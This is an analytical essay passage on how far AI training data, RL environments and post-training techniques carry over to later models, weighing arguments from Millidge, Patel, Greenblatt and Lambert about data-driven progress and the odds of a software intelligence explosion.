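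Evidence from current models covers much smaller changes of technique. DeepSeek's old post-training worked about as well on V3.2-Exp, which has a new attention mechanism, but Ai2's worked less well on the redesigned Olmo Hybrid. How much effectiveness post-training loses when it is reused therefore probably depends on the technique. Assets that teach AI research itself are the most exposed to this loss.

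Much more efficient learning would also make old data less valuable. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of each job. A system that learned as efficiently as a person would need only a fraction of that, so its developer would have little reason to preserve years of task-specific training data.

### How much software progress is better data

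Whether past gains will keep accumulating also depends on where they came from. Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in 2026 and estimated software progress at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by 90% each year. The underlying estimates mostly measure pretraining, because developers publish too little about their post-training compute.

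If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. The review finds it hard to attribute such a gain to design changes, since the two models are not so different, and offers two other explanations.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to larger datasets that more closely match the tasks people care about, including many synthetic math and coding problems. This is a judgement from experience, and Millidge proposes testing it by training old and new architectures on both old and new data with the same compute.

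In one such experiment, described in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and collaborators took one public dataset and one published model recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale tested, better data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and better model recipes were worth a 3.7-fold increase.

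In the experiment, adding an effect for the dataset to an effect for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a good dataset generally helped both old and new recipes. The separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold if they were independent, but changing both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Either the two kinds of improvement partly replace each other, or the measurements are noisy.

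The result is encouraging but indirect evidence about successor models. All the models were tiny by current standards, and small models may benefit more from carefully chosen data because they have less capacity to spare for low-quality data. The experiment covered only pretraining. Most of the datasets were also selected from the same archive of web pages, and filtering can improve a fixed archive only so far.

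The second explanation is that some improvements yield larger efficiency gains as developers use more compute. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most pretraining efficiency gains of the past decade to such innovations. According to Epoch AI, the project found that a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network, at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. That is a very long extrapolation from small experiments, but it shows how the growing gains from a few old ideas could look like a steady stream of new ideas while developers were buying more hardware.

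The two explanations have different implications for a software intelligence explosion. Analysts often describe the returns to software research with a number r, where doubling cumulative research multiplies software efficiency by 2ʳ. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Eth and Davidson estimate that once hardware stops growing, r would be roughly 0.5 to 2 and the probability of an explosion would be 30% to 60%. Epoch AI points out that earlier estimates of r assumed software progress of only threefold a year, so a faster rate would raise them. But if much of the measured progress came from larger training runs, research contributed less and r should be lower. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports a calculation in which accounting for limited compute cuts the returns by about a factor of three, to below 1.

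Gains from data may depend less on hardware. Epoch AI's review raises the possibility that better RL environments alone could sustain an intelligence explosion, though how far this could go is unknown. It concludes that an explosion is still possible, but less likely than its author thought before the review.

### A costly catalogue or a reusable pipeline

If data drives progress, the cost of making new data for each skill matters a lot. Millidge compares the current approach to expert systems, earlier AI programs with specialists' knowledge written directly into them. Now specialists write example answers and explain their reasoning, and developers train models to imitate them. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025. Millidge argues that covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive, and that the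 need to do so suggests models still lack a basic ability to learn.

Patel reaches a similar view in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, teaching them in advance to use a web browser or a spreadsheet is pointless. If they won't, AI that can do most human work is not close. In one example, a biologist has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a particular kind of cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel argues that a worker faces many such small tasks, which differ between laboratories and from day to day, and that nobody can build a training program for each. By June 2026, Patel was estimating on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that each skill required at least hundreds of experts to write examples and scoring rubrics.

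The opposing view is that developers have built a pipeline in which they find a valuable skill that models lack, make data and environments that teach it, and include that material in every later training run. Each skill may cost a lot to add, but the developer pays most of that cost once, while the finished model can serve millions of users. The pipeline also gets cheaper as AI systems take over more of the work, as when Prime Intellect's agents wrote thousands of tasks with little supervision. Stronger base models may also need less data for each new skill.

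Patel accepts that it is more efficient to build common skills, such as using a browser or terminal, into a model once than to have every copy learn them separately. But most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to a company, which an AI developer can't easily collect in advance.

The two sides could both be right about reuse, because in the accumulation model c can be high while new gains are small and expensive. They disagree about how many skills remain to be taught separately, which depends on how well models generalise. If learning to use one accounting program helps with all the others, the pipeline could cover most office work before long. If it doesn't, a developer could reuse all its earlier work and still have a huge number of skills left to teach.

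### Greenblatt and Patel on human expertise

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects better RL environments to matter a great deal but not to speed up progress beyond its existing trend. He argues that a steady trend in AI capabilities is the sum of many advances, several of which looked like breakthroughs to the people working on them. Better environments probably drove part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so the trend already includes them. If companies now move more staff into building environments, those people will leave other projects that were almost as productive.

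The evidence for this is that past progress has been regular, but Greenblatt notes that the trend continued partly because companies kept increasing their effort exponentially. That regularity is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if hardware stayed fixed and AI systems did the research.

Knowledge of how to make good environments should improve over time, but Greenblatt also expects it to carry over to models several years later less well than other kinds of algorithmic progress. No measurement directly supports or contradicts this prediction, but it fits what happens to tasks as models improve. A team that is good at writing problems for a weak model may have to relearn what challenges a stronger one.

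Patel and Greenblatt argued about human expertise in a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode, *Ryan Greenblatt – Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. Patel believes that much of the recent improvement in coding and other work comes from expert judgement stored in environments and example answers. As evidence, Patel cites the size of the data industry and a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize.

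Greenblatt replied that developers spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data, so spending is weak evidence that data is the main driver. Patel answered that oil accounts for only about 1.5% of economic output, yet the economy would stop without it. Both points are fair, since neither a small share of spending nor a high price for one company establishes how much progress would slow without an input.

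Greenblatt's stronger argument is that environments have improved since 2024 because developers have learned which environments they want and how to structure them, and because they use large amounts of AI labour to build them. Greenblatt thinks these changes matter much more than hiring additional experts, and that removing the last two doublings in expert-made data would not make a huge difference to AI research. Similarly, most improvements in pretraining came from learning how to select web pages, which AI researchers could do by running experiments.

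If so, the know-how for making data is worth more than the data itself, and a developer could recreate old data cheaply for each new base. But Greenblatt expected this know-how to become outdated relatively fast. The two positions are compatible only if developers, or their AI systems, can keep updating the know-how at a reasonable cost.

The two also disagree about how well training generalises. Greenblatt expects training in many varied environments to teach models to pick up unfamiliar work quickly, much as they now learn their way around a large codebase in under an hour. Patel doubts that this will extend to tasks such as running a company or negotiating a treaty, where feedback is slow and relevant data is scarce. After the debate, Patel wrote that Greenblatt had made a good case that several years of progress could plausibly happen in one.

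### Lambert on what slows progress

Lambert puts less weight on the supply of experts and more on the difficulty of combining improvements. In *State of play of AI progress*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in April 2025, he describes progress as the result of data research on one area after another. Developers choose a target benchmark, buy or make training data that closely resembles it, and improve quickly. Rapid gains on many benchmarks therefore show that developers can solve the problems they focus on, but not that general intelligence is accelerating.

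Lambert's evidence comes largely from building models. The Tülu 3 team found that a small synthetic dataset for following instructions also improved mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily optimising a score. Post-training at large developers involves training, and sometimes merging, many intermediate versions to add new abilities without damaging old ones. On this account, a developer that inherits all the old assets still has to make them fit together, and this takes more work as the number of assets grows.

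Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, from March 2026, accepts that AI systems are becoming central to AI development but predicts roughly linear progress. Lambert gives three main reasons:

- **Narrow automation.** Agents are good at improving one number, while the best researchers balance many goals at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in getting there without harming other skills.
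- **Diminishing returns to more agents.** Copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas, and they still depend on a few people for direction. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that can't run in parallel limits the total speedup. If 10% of the work has to happen in sequence, even 10,000 agents can't make the job more than ten times as fast.
- **Competition for resources.** People decide which projects receive expensive compute, and Lambert doubts that companies will hand billions of dollars' worth to agents working alone.

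A reader who thinks an explosion is likely replied at length in the comments on Lambert's 2025 article. The reader accepts that AI research is messy and that automating only the coding would bring a limited speedup. But the forecast Lambert criticised assumes AI systems that are better than people at the whole job, including the messy work with data. Such systems could also take over the work of setting direction, which Lambert says holds agents back. Lambert's observations are good evidence about how research works now, but weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation.

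OpenAI reported rising but uneven success rates for its own research agents, which fit both accounts. If Lambert is right, such gains will slow as tasks become broader, but if the opposing argument is right, they will continue until little human work remains.

### Experiments that could narrow the dispute

Greenblatt proposed a comparison that would separate the effect of expertise from the effect of method. A strong current model would build one post-training pipeline using the best current methods, internet data and very little help from human experts. A second pipeline would use 2024 methods and a great deal of expert work. Greenblatt expects the first to do quite well. However, the model building the pipeline may be as capable as the one it is improving, so the result could depend heavily on which base model the experiment used.

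An extension of Patel's grid would measure inheritance more directly. Researchers could take the demonstrations, preference pairs and environments that developers used in each of several successive years and apply each year's set to base models from all of those years. A set that produced almost the same gain on every later base would have a value of c close to 1. If its gain shrank, they would need to check whether the new base already had the skill or had failed to learn it. They could also record the compute and staff time for each combination to show how much of a lost gain a developer could recover and what resources that would require.
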